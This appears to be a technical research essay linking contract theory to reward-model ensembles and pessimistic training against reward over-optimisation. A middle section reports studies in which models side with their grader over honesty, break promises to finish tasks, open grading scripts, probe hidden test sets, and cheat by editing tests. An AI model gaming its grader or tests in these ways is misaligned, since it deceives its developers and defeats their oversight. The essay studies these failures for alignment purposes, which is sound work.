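The principal in the contract knows what each outcome is worth, what each action costs and how likely each result is, and she works backwards from the action she wants to the payment schemes that will produce it. The schemes only have to deter the agent from the wrong actions, so they can be very poor descriptions of her interests. A sale in either region is worth 2 to the salesman's employer, for example, yet each of her schemes pays only for sales in one region. The members of an ensemble, by contrast, are all estimates of the same true reward. They disagree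 where the annotators' comparisons leave room for disagreement, not because anyone designed them to deter a particular kind of bad response.

In this respect a learned reward is more like what economists call an incomplete contract. Dütting and colleagues note that economists have mostly explained vague contracts by the difficulty of writing precise ones, since the parties may be unable to foresee, describe or verify every outcome, or unable to afford it. They suggest that a principal may want the vagueness. Developers mostly do not want it in a learned reward, and disagreement within an ensemble roughly indicates how much their comparisons left unspecified.

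The consistency condition fails because the developer lacks the same knowledge. The principal adjusts her schemes until they all pay the same on average for the action she wants. A developer cannot make the reward models give the best policy the same average score, because nobody has identified that policy. As a partial substitute, the developer can subtract from each reward model its average score over the reference policy's responses. The models' average scores then match at the start of training, but not for the policy that training produces. Some such adjustment matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If one model scored every response lower than the others did, it would always set the minimum, and the others would have no effect. Contract theorists would call such a set ordered, and an ordered set is ambiguity-proof.

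### When the principal is the cautious one

In another branch of contract theory, the principal is the cautious party. She knows too little to predict how a contract will turn out, so she chooses the one with the best worst case for herself. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) describes a well-known model of this kind by Gabriel Carroll (2015), in which she knows some of the agent's possible actions but he may have any number of others. Carroll proves that a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, has the best worst case.

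Sharing the output protects the principal against methods she doesn't know about. Suppose she knows of one method, which costs the agent 4 and produces something worth 16, and she offers him half of whatever he produces. The known method leaves him 8 − 4 = 4. He will switch only to a method that leaves him at least as much, so whatever methods he has, his half must be worth at least 4 on average, and so must hers. Suppose instead that she pays him 4 for a success worth 16 and nothing otherwise. The known method then leaves him with nothing after effort. If he also has a method that takes no effort and succeeds once in a hundred attempts, he prefers it because it earns him 0.04 on average, and she is left with 0.12.

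Over-optimisation has the same structure, with unfamiliar responses in place of unfamiliar methods. But a developer cannot use Carroll's remedy, which pays the agent a share of what the principal values. The principal can do this because she observes what each outcome is worth once it has happened. The developer cannot observe the true reward of each response, and would simply train on it if they could.

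Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen reach a similar conclusion under a different kind of uncertainty. Their principal knows the cost of every action and its expected worth, but not how likely each outcome is. Here too, a linear contract maximises her worst-case profit. The reason is easiest to see when the worst outcome is worth nothing. Under a linear contract, the expected payment for an action depends only on its expected worth, which the principal knows. Under any other contract, she must allow for the possibility that each action produces either the worst outcome or the best. Only two of the contract's payments then matter, and the expected payment is a fixed amount plus a share of the expected worth. A linear contract with the same share gives the agent the same incentives and saves the fixed amount.

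This protection can reduce what the principal earns. If an agent can produce 1 with no effort or 3 with an effort of 4/3, a bonus of 4/3 for the better result leaves the principal 5/3, while no linear contract leaves her more than 1. In problems with n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. But contracts that exploit exact knowledge can look very strange. One of the paper's examples has an optimal contract that pays about 3.93 for an outcome worth 5, about 2.04 for one worth 5.1 and nothing for one worth 5.2, which would give the agent good reason to hide his best results.

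A developer who trains on the lowest score is more like these cautious principals than like the employer who exploits a cautious salesman, because the developer is the one who lacks knowledge and uses the minimum for protection. The match is imperfect because the cautious principal knows what she values but is unsure what the agent can do or what will result. The developer can sample as many responses from the policy as the budget allows, but is unsure what they are worth.

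Worst-case optimisation over an ensemble may most closely match the choice facing the person with the urns in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, who has no agent to deal with. The ensemble corresponds to the set of probability distributions, and each policy to an act.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) also study gaming directly. Their paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In the model, an agent divides effort between several activities, some of which the principal can measure only with error or not at all. The principal pays him a fixed amount plus a rate for each measured result.

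With two activities, of which only one is measurable, the best rate in the simplest case (no measurement error) is

rate = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured activity, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The C terms describe how the agent's costs rise, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that one extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of drill is worth 3, an extra hour of discussion is worth 4, and each hour of drill displaces half an hour of discussion. The best rate is then 3 − (½ × 4) = 1, a third of what the drill is worth. If each hour of drill displaced a whole hour of discussion, the formula would give 3 − 4 = −1. A negative rate would reward lower test results, which a teacher can always produce, so the principal does best to ignore the tests, however accurate they are.

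Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a building contractor. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the job is worthless without some care. The contractor minds only how much he works in total, not how he divides that work between speed and care, and he will do a certain amount without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time would make him put all his effort into speed, so the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if he is risk-neutral.

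A reward model also measures some aspects of a good response better than others. Lowering the rate in a contract corresponds to raising β in training, because the solution depends on the score divided by β. Neither change improves the measure itself. A fixed wage corresponds to leaving the reference policy as it is. The result for the contractor depends on whether he is willing to do decent work without a bonus, so by analogy the case for weak optimisation is strongest when the reference policy is already good.

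The same result shows that if every scheme in a set ignores the contractor's care, adding more schemes that ignore it will not stop him from neglecting it, because the scheme that pays least ignores it too.

### Keeping the agent guessing

Where the principal can measure every task, she may be able to reduce gaming by hiding how much each one counts. Jeremy Bentham recommended this in 1830 for civil service examinations, reasoning that candidates who do not know what will come up have to study everything. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when such opacity benefits the principal.

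In their model, an agent has two tasks, and only he knows which is more costly to him. His marginal cost of effort is λ times as high on that task as on the other. The principal sees a noisy measure of his effort on each task and wants him to work on both. Her benefit is (δ · lower effort + higher effort)/(δ + 1), so when δ is large, she cares mostly about the task on which he works less.

Suppose she tells him the pay rates in advance. He will work on both tasks only if the task he finds harder pays exactly λ times as much as the other, and she does not know which task that is. If she offers two contracts and lets him choose, the contract designed for one type of agent pays a high rate for the task the other type finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts can induce both types to work on both tasks, even if the hidden preference between the tasks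 is slight.

The opaque alternative uses two pay schedules. One pays a rate b for the first task and kb for the second, where k is between −1 and 1, and the other swaps the rates. The principal commits to choosing between them at random after the agent has done the work. An agent who dislikes risk can insure himself by evening out his efforts. If γ measures his dislike of risk and k is below 1/λ, the difference between his two efforts is

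ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / (γ · b · (1 − k))

as long as he works on both tasks. Suppose that only one task will count (k = 0), that b = 1, and that the dearer task costs 1.2 times as much. An agent with γ = 4 puts in 0.23 on his cheaper task and 0.19 on the other. With γ = 1 the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12, and with γ below about 0.4 he ignores the dearer task altogether.

Opacity makes the agent bear extra risk, and the principal has to compensate him for it. She does better with announced rates if she knows which task he prefers, if he hardly minds risk, or if δ is no larger than λ, which makes it more efficient to let him specialise. Opacity is better for her when his preference between the tasks is very weak, when he is very averse to risk and the measures contain little noise, or when the noise is small or nearly the same for both tasks. In each of these cases, her profit approaches what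 she could earn if she knew his type, provided she values balance enough.

This is ordinary risk aversion with known probabilities. Ederer, Holden and Meyer stress in an earlier version, *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2014), that their results do not depend on ambiguity aversion. The results do depend on risk aversion, which a policy trained to maximise its average score does not have. If a developer picked one reward model at random to score each response, the policy's expected reward would be the average over the ensemble.

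The earlier version also studies "ex post discretion", which is much closer to training on the lowest score. The principal looks at both results and then decides which schedule to apply. The work is already done by then, so she chooses the schedule that pays less, which gives b for the worse result and kb for the better one.

This rule can work even on an agent who is indifferent to risk. Suppose the measures contain no noise and k is below 1/λ. While the agent's easier task is ahead, another unit of effort on it earns him kb, but the same exertion on the harder task earns b/λ, which is more. Once the harder task is ahead, the easier one pays better. He therefore keeps his effort on the two exactly equal. Ederer and colleagues find that, with noise and an agent who dislikes risk, discretion produces more balanced effort than random choice, exposes the agent to less risk, and earns the principal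 at least as much.

A developer who uses the per-response minimum does the same thing, applying the lowest of the scores for each response. Secrecy contributes nothing in the noise-free case, because the agent knows the rule and can work out his pay. Ederer and colleagues point out that if the principal could use pay rules of any shape, some announced rule would always do better than the random choice. They restrict themselves to linear schedules partly because people find complicated rules hard to follow, but software that computes a minimum doesn't have this difficulty.

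In the contract model, however, each measure tracks effort that the principal wants, apart from random noise, so holding the agent to the worse result makes him do more of something useful. Training a policy on its lowest score helps only if a response that one reward model overrates gets a more accurate score from another.

### What the policy knows of its grader

The salesman chooses only once, but a policy has far more opportunity to adapt because training adjusts its weights after each batch of scores. A consistent weakness in the ensemble can therefore shape the policy even if the policy has no internal representation of the ensemble. Some current models also reason about how developers will score them.

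In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how far such reasoning determines behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its actions depend on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever automated process scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike, so the researchers had to find a way to tell them apart.

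Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. The team instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts, that described the grader's preferences as established fact but never showed a model acting on them. In early trials, a model that learned that one party liked a certain coding style often inferred that other parties liked it too, so a change in style did not show which party's preferences the model was following.

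The final design therefore gave two parties conflicting preferences. For instance, one copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while a second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is how much more often the copies follow the grader's supposed preference than the other party's.

The team applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other parties grew during training. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively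 little, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. In the documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the opposite.

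| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the other checkpoint after learning that the grader rewards honesty, but much less honest after learning the opposite. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

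To check the method, the team tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The team also trained three models, each to please one particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader.

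The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The team also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. Differences in how convincing the documents were could distort the gap for any one model, but they cannot easily explain why the same documents affected later checkpoints more.

These results count against any defence that depends on keeping a policy ignorant of its grader. The o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test set. In an example from the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive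 Beliefs* (2026), a late checkpoint answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones.

Training on the lowest score does not depend on keeping the policy ignorant of the rule. A policy that knows the rule gains nothing by guessing which reward model will count, because the lowest score always counts. But it can use that knowledge to look for responses that every reward model in the ensemble overrates. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but it is no longer safe to assume this of newer models.

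An ensemble is also still a grader, so a policy can earn high worst-case scores either because it gives good responses for their own sake or because it has learned what the ensemble rewards. The scores alone do not show which. Anyone who saw only that condition would have taken the late checkpoint's 9 per cent for a success.

A developer might hope to exploit reward-seeking by leaving the policy unsure which of several graders will judge it, as the employer does with the salesman. This would work only if the policy responded to uncertainty by preparing for the worst. Højmark and colleagues gave each model one definite account of what the grader rewards, so their results do not show how a model behaves when it is unsure. It might prepare for the worst, optimise for the most likely grader, or try to find out which grader it faces.

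## Where the minimum is taken: outcome, response or policy

A developer with several reward models can train a policy on the lowest score each response receives, or can average each reward model's scores over all the policy's responses and train on the lowest average. Researchers call both methods worst-case or pessimistic training, but the two methods can favour very different policies. Only the second follows the max-min rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which a person averages over chance before looking for the worst case.

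### Two objectives

Suppose the ensemble contains reward models r₁ to r_K, and let E over π stand for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses to them. The per-response minimum gives a policy the value

E over π of [ min over i of rᵢ(x, y) ]

and the per-policy minimum gives it the value

min over i of [ E over π of rᵢ(x, y) ]

Taking the minimum for each response and then averaging never gives a higher value than taking the minimum of the reward models' average scores. A response's lowest score is at most the score that any given rᵢ assigns to it, so the average of the lowest scores is at most the average of rᵢ for every i. The two values are equal only when a single reward model gives the lowest score, or ties for it, on every response the policy produces.

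### The salesman's contract as a set of scores

The employer in the earlier example pays a bonus of 3/2 for a sale in one region, without telling the salesman which region counts. The comparison between contracts and training matched responses with outcomes, such as a northern sale. Here it is more useful to treat each of the salesman's actions as a response, and each payment scheme as a reward model that scores an action by its expected pay minus the cost of effort. The true reward corresponds to the action's value to the employer before she pays him.

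| Response | Score if the north counts | Score if the south counts | Lower score | Mean score | Worth to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: work the north | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 3: work the south | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 4: work both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose first that the employer takes the minimum for each outcome, paying the lower of the two bonuses for every sale. A northern sale earns 3/2 under one scheme and nothing under the other, so the salesman gets nothing for it. He gets nothing for a southern sale either, so he stays at home and the employer gets 0.

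If the principal takes the minimum for each response, working a single region scores −1/4, which is worse than the 0 for staying at home. Working both regions also scores 0. By convention, the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so he works both, which is worth 2 to her.

If the employer takes the minimum for the policy as a whole, the salesman does better with the even mix of actions 2 and 3 that Dütting and colleagues describe, which scores 1/8 under both schemes. No policy scores higher, because no response has a mean score above 1/8 across the two schemes, and the lower of two averages cannot exceed their mean. The employer's gross reward is now 1.

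The 2 in this comparison depends on the tie-break, which training does not provide. If the reference policy gives all four responses equal probability and β = 0.1, training on the per-response minimum produces a policy that stays at home 46 per cent of the time and works both regions another 46 per cent. Its average worth to the employer is 1, no better than under the per-policy minimum. A bonus of 2 breaks the tie, because working both regions then scores 1/4 under either scheme. With the same reference policy and β, the per-response minimum then yields an average worth of 1.84 and the per-policy minimum 1.30.

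For an ordinary chatbot, the outcome is the same as the response, because the reward models score the finished text. The two differ when a response has uncertain results, as when an AI agent runs a program and the reward models score what happens.

### One fixed reward, or a chance to hedge

The per-response minimum defines a single function, r_min(x, y), which the developer can compute for any response without knowing the rest of the policy. The exact solution for a single reward therefore applies, with r_min as the reward, and the policy no longer faces any ambiguity. Randomising between responses has no benefit, because their average r_min cannot exceed the highest r_min among them. A KL penalty still spreads the policy over many responses, but this spread comes from the penalty, not from ambiguity. The result then depends on how accurate r_min is, as it would with any single reward model.

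Under the per-policy minimum, a policy can score well by alternating between responses that different reward models overrate. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A sound answer has a true reward of 1, and both reward models score it 1. A long-winded answer and a flattering answer each have a true reward of 0, but the first model scores the long-winded one 4 and the flattering one 0, while the second model does the reverse. The per-response minimum is 1 for the sound answer and 0 for the other two, so maximising it selects the sound answer. But a policy that gives the long-winded and flattering answers equally often averages 2 under each reward model, so it scores higher than the sound answer under the per-policy minimum, although its true reward is 0.

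Hedging across bad answers scores lower with a larger ensemble. If each of K reward models overrates a different one of K bad answers by e points, an even mix of the bad answers scores e/K under every model. For e = 4 and K = 5 that is 0.8, which is less than the sound answer scores. If two of the five models overrate each bad answer, and each model overrates two bad answers, the mix scores 1.6 and beats the sound answer. The per-response minimum is still 0 for every bad answer, since at least one model scores it correctly.

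A policy can hedge even if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The per-policy minimum also averages over prompts, so the policy could be long-winded about history and flattering about poetry. A developer can block this by taking the lowest average separately for each prompt and then averaging over prompts. This value lies between the per-response and per-policy minimums, and the policy can still hedge between several answers to one prompt.

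Batch size matters for a similar reason. Training software estimates averages from a batch of sampled responses, and the minimum of a few noisy averages tends to be lower than the minimum of the true averages. With one response per batch, it is the per-response minimum. For the salesman's even mix of north and south, the expected minimum is −1/4 with one response per batch, −1/16 with two and about 0.02 with eight, and it approaches 1/8 as the batch grows. Staying at home is worth 0, so the mix looks better than staying at home in batches of eight but worse in batches of two.

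The two objectives can also be seen as one rule applied to different sets of rewards. If the developer adds r_min to the ensemble, the per-policy minimum over the enlarged ensemble equals the per-response minimum over the original one, because the average of r_min is never above the average of any other member. Hedging works only when no single reward function in the set is low on all the overrated responses. A handful of separately trained reward models will rarely include such a function, but a rich enough class of functions may.

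### The link with averaging

The per-policy minimum does not change if we add to the set all weighted averages of the reward models, where the weights wᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The same is true of payment schemes.

The minimax theorem then applies, as it did for the agent who could toss coins, because the developer's objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy (a mix of two policies is worth at least the corresponding mix of their values). So there are weights w* for which the max-min policy is also a best response to one fixed reward, the weighted average of the models. With a KL penalty the solution takes a familiar form:

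π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( Σᵢ w*ᵢ rᵢ(x, y) / β )

The weights w* are those under which the policy can gain least from training. They minimise the average over prompts of β · log Z_w(x), where Z_w(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x, y)/β). This function is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Only reward models with the lowest average score under π* can receive positive weight.

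For the salesman, if the scheme in which the north counts has weight w, working the north scores (3w − 1)/4 and working the south scores (2 − 3w)/4. The higher of these scores is smallest at w = 1/2, where both are 1/8, so the fixed reward is the plain mean of the two schemes.

Without a KL penalty, a best response to this mean need not be a max-min policy. Always working the north scores 1/8 on the mean, as the even mix does, but its worst case is −1/4. Training on the mean alone could produce either policy or any mixture of the two. A KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so each fixed reward has exactly one best response, and the best response to the reward with weights w* must be the max-min policy. If the reference policy gives actions 2 and 3 equal probability, so does the solution.

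The per-policy minimum is therefore less cautious than it sounds. It can shift weight towards reward models that give the policy low scores, but it cannot penalise a response just because the models disagree about it. In the example of the three answers, the long-winded and flattering answers each have a mean score of 2 and the sound answer has 1, so averaging the models fails in the same way as the per-policy minimum. The per-response minimum avoids this failure because it puts all the weight on whichever model scores a given response lowest, so the weights can differ between responses.

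### Which minimum published methods use

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) take the minimum separately for each response. They score each sampled response to a prompt with every reward model and use the lowest score. They also test the mean, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between models, both calculated for each response. This is convenient because reinforcement learning software takes one number per response, and best-of-n sampling ranks responses by such a number.

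The per-policy minimum is more common in theoretical work. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the finite ensemble with a whole class R of possible reward functions, and look for the policy that solves

max over π, min over r in R of { η · [ E over π of r − E over π_base of r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r) }

L(r) is the usual loss on the annotators' comparisons, averaged over the data, and η sets the weight of the policy's reward relative to this loss. For the baseline policy π_base, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data. In effect, an opponent chooses r to make the policy look bad but incurs a penalty for every comparison that r fits poorly. The opponent must choose one reward function for the whole policy, so the minimum is per-policy.

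Liu and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum to turn the problem into a practical algorithm, and they state when this is allowed. The class R must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded). For any two reward functions in R and any weights, R must also contain a single function whose objective, for every policy, is no higher than the weighted average of the two functions' objectives. A finite ensemble usually doesn't meet this second condition, but a convex class, one that contains all weighted averages of its members, does because the average reward is linear in r and the loss is convex in r.

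After the exchange, the best policy for each reward is known exactly, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy. This leaves the sum of two ordinary training losses, and the developer never has to compute the worst-case minimum. One is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, treating β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward. The other, with weight ηβ, is the average of −log π over the baseline responses, which trains the policy to imitate them.

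To see the effect of the imitation loss, suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. Any policy that sometimes gives a and never gives b minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives c half the time. Adding the imitation loss moves all the probability to a. In the original problem, the opponent can lower c's score without fitting the data any worse, because no comparison involves c.

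Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, use a similar per-policy objective with a baseline, but they replace the KL penalty with a weighted entropy bonus, −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y), which favours policies that spread their probability widely. In their main version, w(y) is one divided by the response length. Like the KL penalty, the bonus makes the objective strictly concave. They too impose conditions on the class of rewards before exchanging the maximum and the minimum.

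Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, apply the per-policy minimum to a finite set of K reward models. They maximise

min over i of [ E over π of rᵢ − E over π_ref of rᵢ ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The paper's second theorem states that the solution is one of the K policies obtained by optimising each reward model separately, πᵢ ∝ π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β), namely the one closest to the reference policy as measured by KL(π_ref ‖ πᵢ). The proof exchanges the maximum and the minimum because the objective is supposedly linear in the reward and convex in the policy (it is in fact concave in the policy, as the exchange requires). But the exchange also needs a suitable set of rewards, such as a convex one. A finite set of different reward models is not convex, and the theorem includes no assumption that would make up for this.

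The salesman's two schemes provide a counterexample. Take β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the four responses equal probability. The policy for the northern scheme alone works the north about 99 per cent of the time, and the policy for the southern scheme is its mirror image. They are equally close to the reference policy, so the theorem allows either. Yet the southern scheme gives the northern policy a very low score, which brings the objective down to about −0.44. The objective is 0 for the reference policy and 0.018 for the true optimum, which comes from the mean of the two schemes and gives actions 2 and 3 a probability of 39 per cent each. The policy the theorem selects is therefore worse than no training, and it fully exploits one of the reward models.

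A simple repair is to include every weighted average of the reward models in the set. The max-min policy is then the closest to the reference policy among those that the set produces. The original statement also holds if the best policy for one reward model gains no more on that model, relative to the reference policy, than on any of the others. A developer can check this by scoring samples. In another version, Fisch and colleagues start from a single reward model and guard against all functions within a certain squared distance of it. The gap does not affect that version, because the set is convex.

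The gap does matter for interpreting the ensemble method of Fisch and colleagues. Its training loss measures how far the reward implied by the policy, β · log(π/π_ref), differs from each reward model, takes the smallest of these mismatches, and adds a penalty for distance from the reference policy. In practice, they choose the smallest mismatch separately for each small batch of examples. This procedure picks the reward model that the policy fits best, which need not be the one that gives the policy the lowest score. Experiments with this loss therefore provide little evidence about the per-policy minimum.

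### Making the scores comparable

Taking a minimum across reward models makes sense only if a given score means the same thing in each model. Training on comparisons does not guarantee this, since it leaves each model's zero point arbitrary for every prompt. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 0, while another gives them 0 and 1. Each response's lowest score is 0, so they tie. Adding 3 to both of the second model's scores makes the lowest scores 2 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Subtracting 3 instead makes them −3 and −2, so B wins. The second model fits the comparisons equally well in all three cases.

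Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, conclude that the minimum and the median are "meaningless" when reward models' scores for a prompt are offset by different constants. The mean avoids this problem because a constant added to one model's scores shifts the mean score of every response to the prompt equally. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean brings the problem back, because shifting one model's scores changes its apparent disagreement with the others by different amounts for different responses.

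Their remedy is to fix the constants while training the reward models. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, they add a small penalty to the usual loss:

−log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The paper adds the penalty to a likelihood to be maximised, but the penalty has the intended effect only when added to a loss. The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the penalty alone determines their sum. With one comparison per prompt, the best constant to add to both scores makes them equal and opposite, so scores of 5 and 3 become 1 and −1.

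The zero point is now the midpoint of the responses that the annotators compared. This works well if all the reward models are trained on the same comparisons, but less well if each is trained on its own. Suppose one model is trained on a pair whose true scores are 3 and 1, and another on a pair for the same prompt whose true scores are 7 and 5. The first model's zero is then at 2 and the second's is at 6, so the second scores every response 4 points lower and always determines the minimum. The penalty also applies only to training prompts, so the zero points may not agree on new ones. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, need no adjustment, because those labels fix the zero point.

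The other approach leaves the reward models unchanged and measures improvement over a baseline, as Liu et al. and Fisch et al. do, so that the arbitrary constants cancel out. If the baseline is the reference policy, the per-policy minimum requires only a single average from each reward model, taken over the scores of the reference policy's responses to the training prompts. The per-response minimum requires a separate average for every prompt, so the developer has to sample and score several reference responses to each one.

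The choice of baseline can change which reward model gives the lowest score. Suppose two models both give the reference policy an average of 0, but they give the preferred responses in the data averages of 1 and 3. A new policy scores 2 with the first model and 2.5 with the second. Subtracting the reference policy's average leaves 2 and 2.5, so the first model gives the lower result. Subtracting the preferred responses' average leaves 1 and −0.5, so the second model does. Liu and colleagues require at least that the data cover the baseline. Otherwise the reward models may give the baseline different scores, and subtracting those scores adds their errors to every other score.

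Neither remedy gives the models a common unit. In principle the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit, because each difference in score corresponds to a particular probability that one response is preferred to the other. But when annotators always prefer one response to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the size of the gap depends on how long and how cautiously the developer trained the model. If two reward models have the same zero point and rank responses identically, but one places every score twice as far from zero, the wider model gives the lower score to every response below zero and the narrower model to every response above it. Training moves the policy towards highly rated responses, so the narrower model increasingly determines the minimum, whether or not it is more accurate.

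## What a worst-case reward guarantees, and on which conditions

Suppose a developer puts the reward models' scores on a common scale, then trains a policy on r_min, the lowest score each response receives from any of the models. If no response fools every reward model at once, the trained policy has a guarantee. The proof takes three lines, so most of the difficulty is in its assumptions.

### The argument for pessimism

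The argument has three premises. First, for every response the policy might produce, at least one reward model does not overrate it, so r_min(x, y) is at most r*(x, y). Each model may be badly wrong on some responses, as long as they do not all overrate the same one. Second, the models and the true reward share a zero point and a unit, since "overrate" has no meaning otherwise. Third, training finds the policy π̂ that is best for r_min with the KL penalty.

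Write J(π) for a policy's true value, which is the average of r* over its responses minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Write J_min(π) for its pessimistic value, with r_min in place of r*. For any rival policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J_min(π̂), because r_min is never above r*

J_min(π̂) ≥ J_min(π), because π̂ is the best policy for r_min

J_min(π) = J(π) − E over π of [r* − r_min], by definition

and therefore

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E over π of [r* − r_min]

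The trained policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. It falls short of a rival policy's true value by at most the average amount by which r_min underestimates the reward of the rival's responses. The rival can be the reference policy, an earlier checkpoint or the best policy. Errors on responses that the rival never gives do not affect the bound.

Maximising a single estimate r̂ gives no such protection. Without the premise that r̂ is at most r*, the same steps lead to

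J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E over π of [r* − r̂] + E over π̂ of [r̂ − r*]

The extra term is the average overrating of the trained policy's responses. Training tends to increase this overrating, so the trained policy can end up much worse than a rival policy whose responses annotators have compared thoroughly.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which this happens. A prompt has four possible responses, and the data contain ten comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy. Two reward functions are possible. The last column shows the lower of the two rewards for each response.

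| Response | Reference probability | First reward | Second reward | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a 12 per cent chance that neither B nor C comes up in the ten comparisons, in which case both rewards fit the data equally well. Suppose the first reward is the true one but the developer trains on the second, with β = 0.1. The trained policy gives C 94 per cent of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. Training on the lower of the two rewards for each response produces a policy that gives A 99 per cent of the time and has an average true reward of 0.50.

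The bound is zero against a rival that always gives A, because r_min is accurate on A. It rises to 1 against a rival that always gives B, but a bound of 1 is useless when no reward exceeds 1. The trained policy loses about half a point to that second rival, but comparisons that never include B or C give no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Coverage of one policy, or of all

To turn the bound into a statement about data, let μ be the distribution of the responses that annotators compared. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

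C(π) = E over π of [ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ]

C(π) equals 1 if the policy gives responses in the same proportions as the data, and grows as the policy favours responses that are rare there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of any error over the policy's responses is at most √C(π) times its root-mean-square size over the data. In the example, C is 2 for always giving A and 20 for always giving B. If r_min has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the data, the trained policy is at most 0.14 worse than always giving A and at most 0.45 worse than always giving B. If the data come from the reference policy, the trained policy is at most 0.1 worse than the reference policy.

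A guarantee that depends only on the rival's coefficient is called "single-policy concentrability", and theorists treat it as the standard of robustness to over-optimisation. The guarantee for plain maximisation also depends on the trained policy's coefficient. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so a general guarantee has to allow for the largest coefficient of any policy. For a language model that number is enormous, because some responses almost never appear in the data.

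Covering even one policy is hard when responses are long. If the rival's coefficient grows by a factor of 1.05 with each token, it reaches about 17,000 for a 200-token response. But reward models generalise to responses they have not seen, so the coefficient can greatly overstate the error.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An ensemble can satisfy the first premise by underrating every response, but the bound is then loose. If r_min is ten points too low on every response, the bound grows by ten points although the trained policy stays the same, because a constant does not affect the choice of policy. Uneven underrating does harm the policy. When the reward models disagree sharply about an unusual but excellent response, r_min is low and the policy avoids that response. The guarantee does not cover improvements that the data cannot support.

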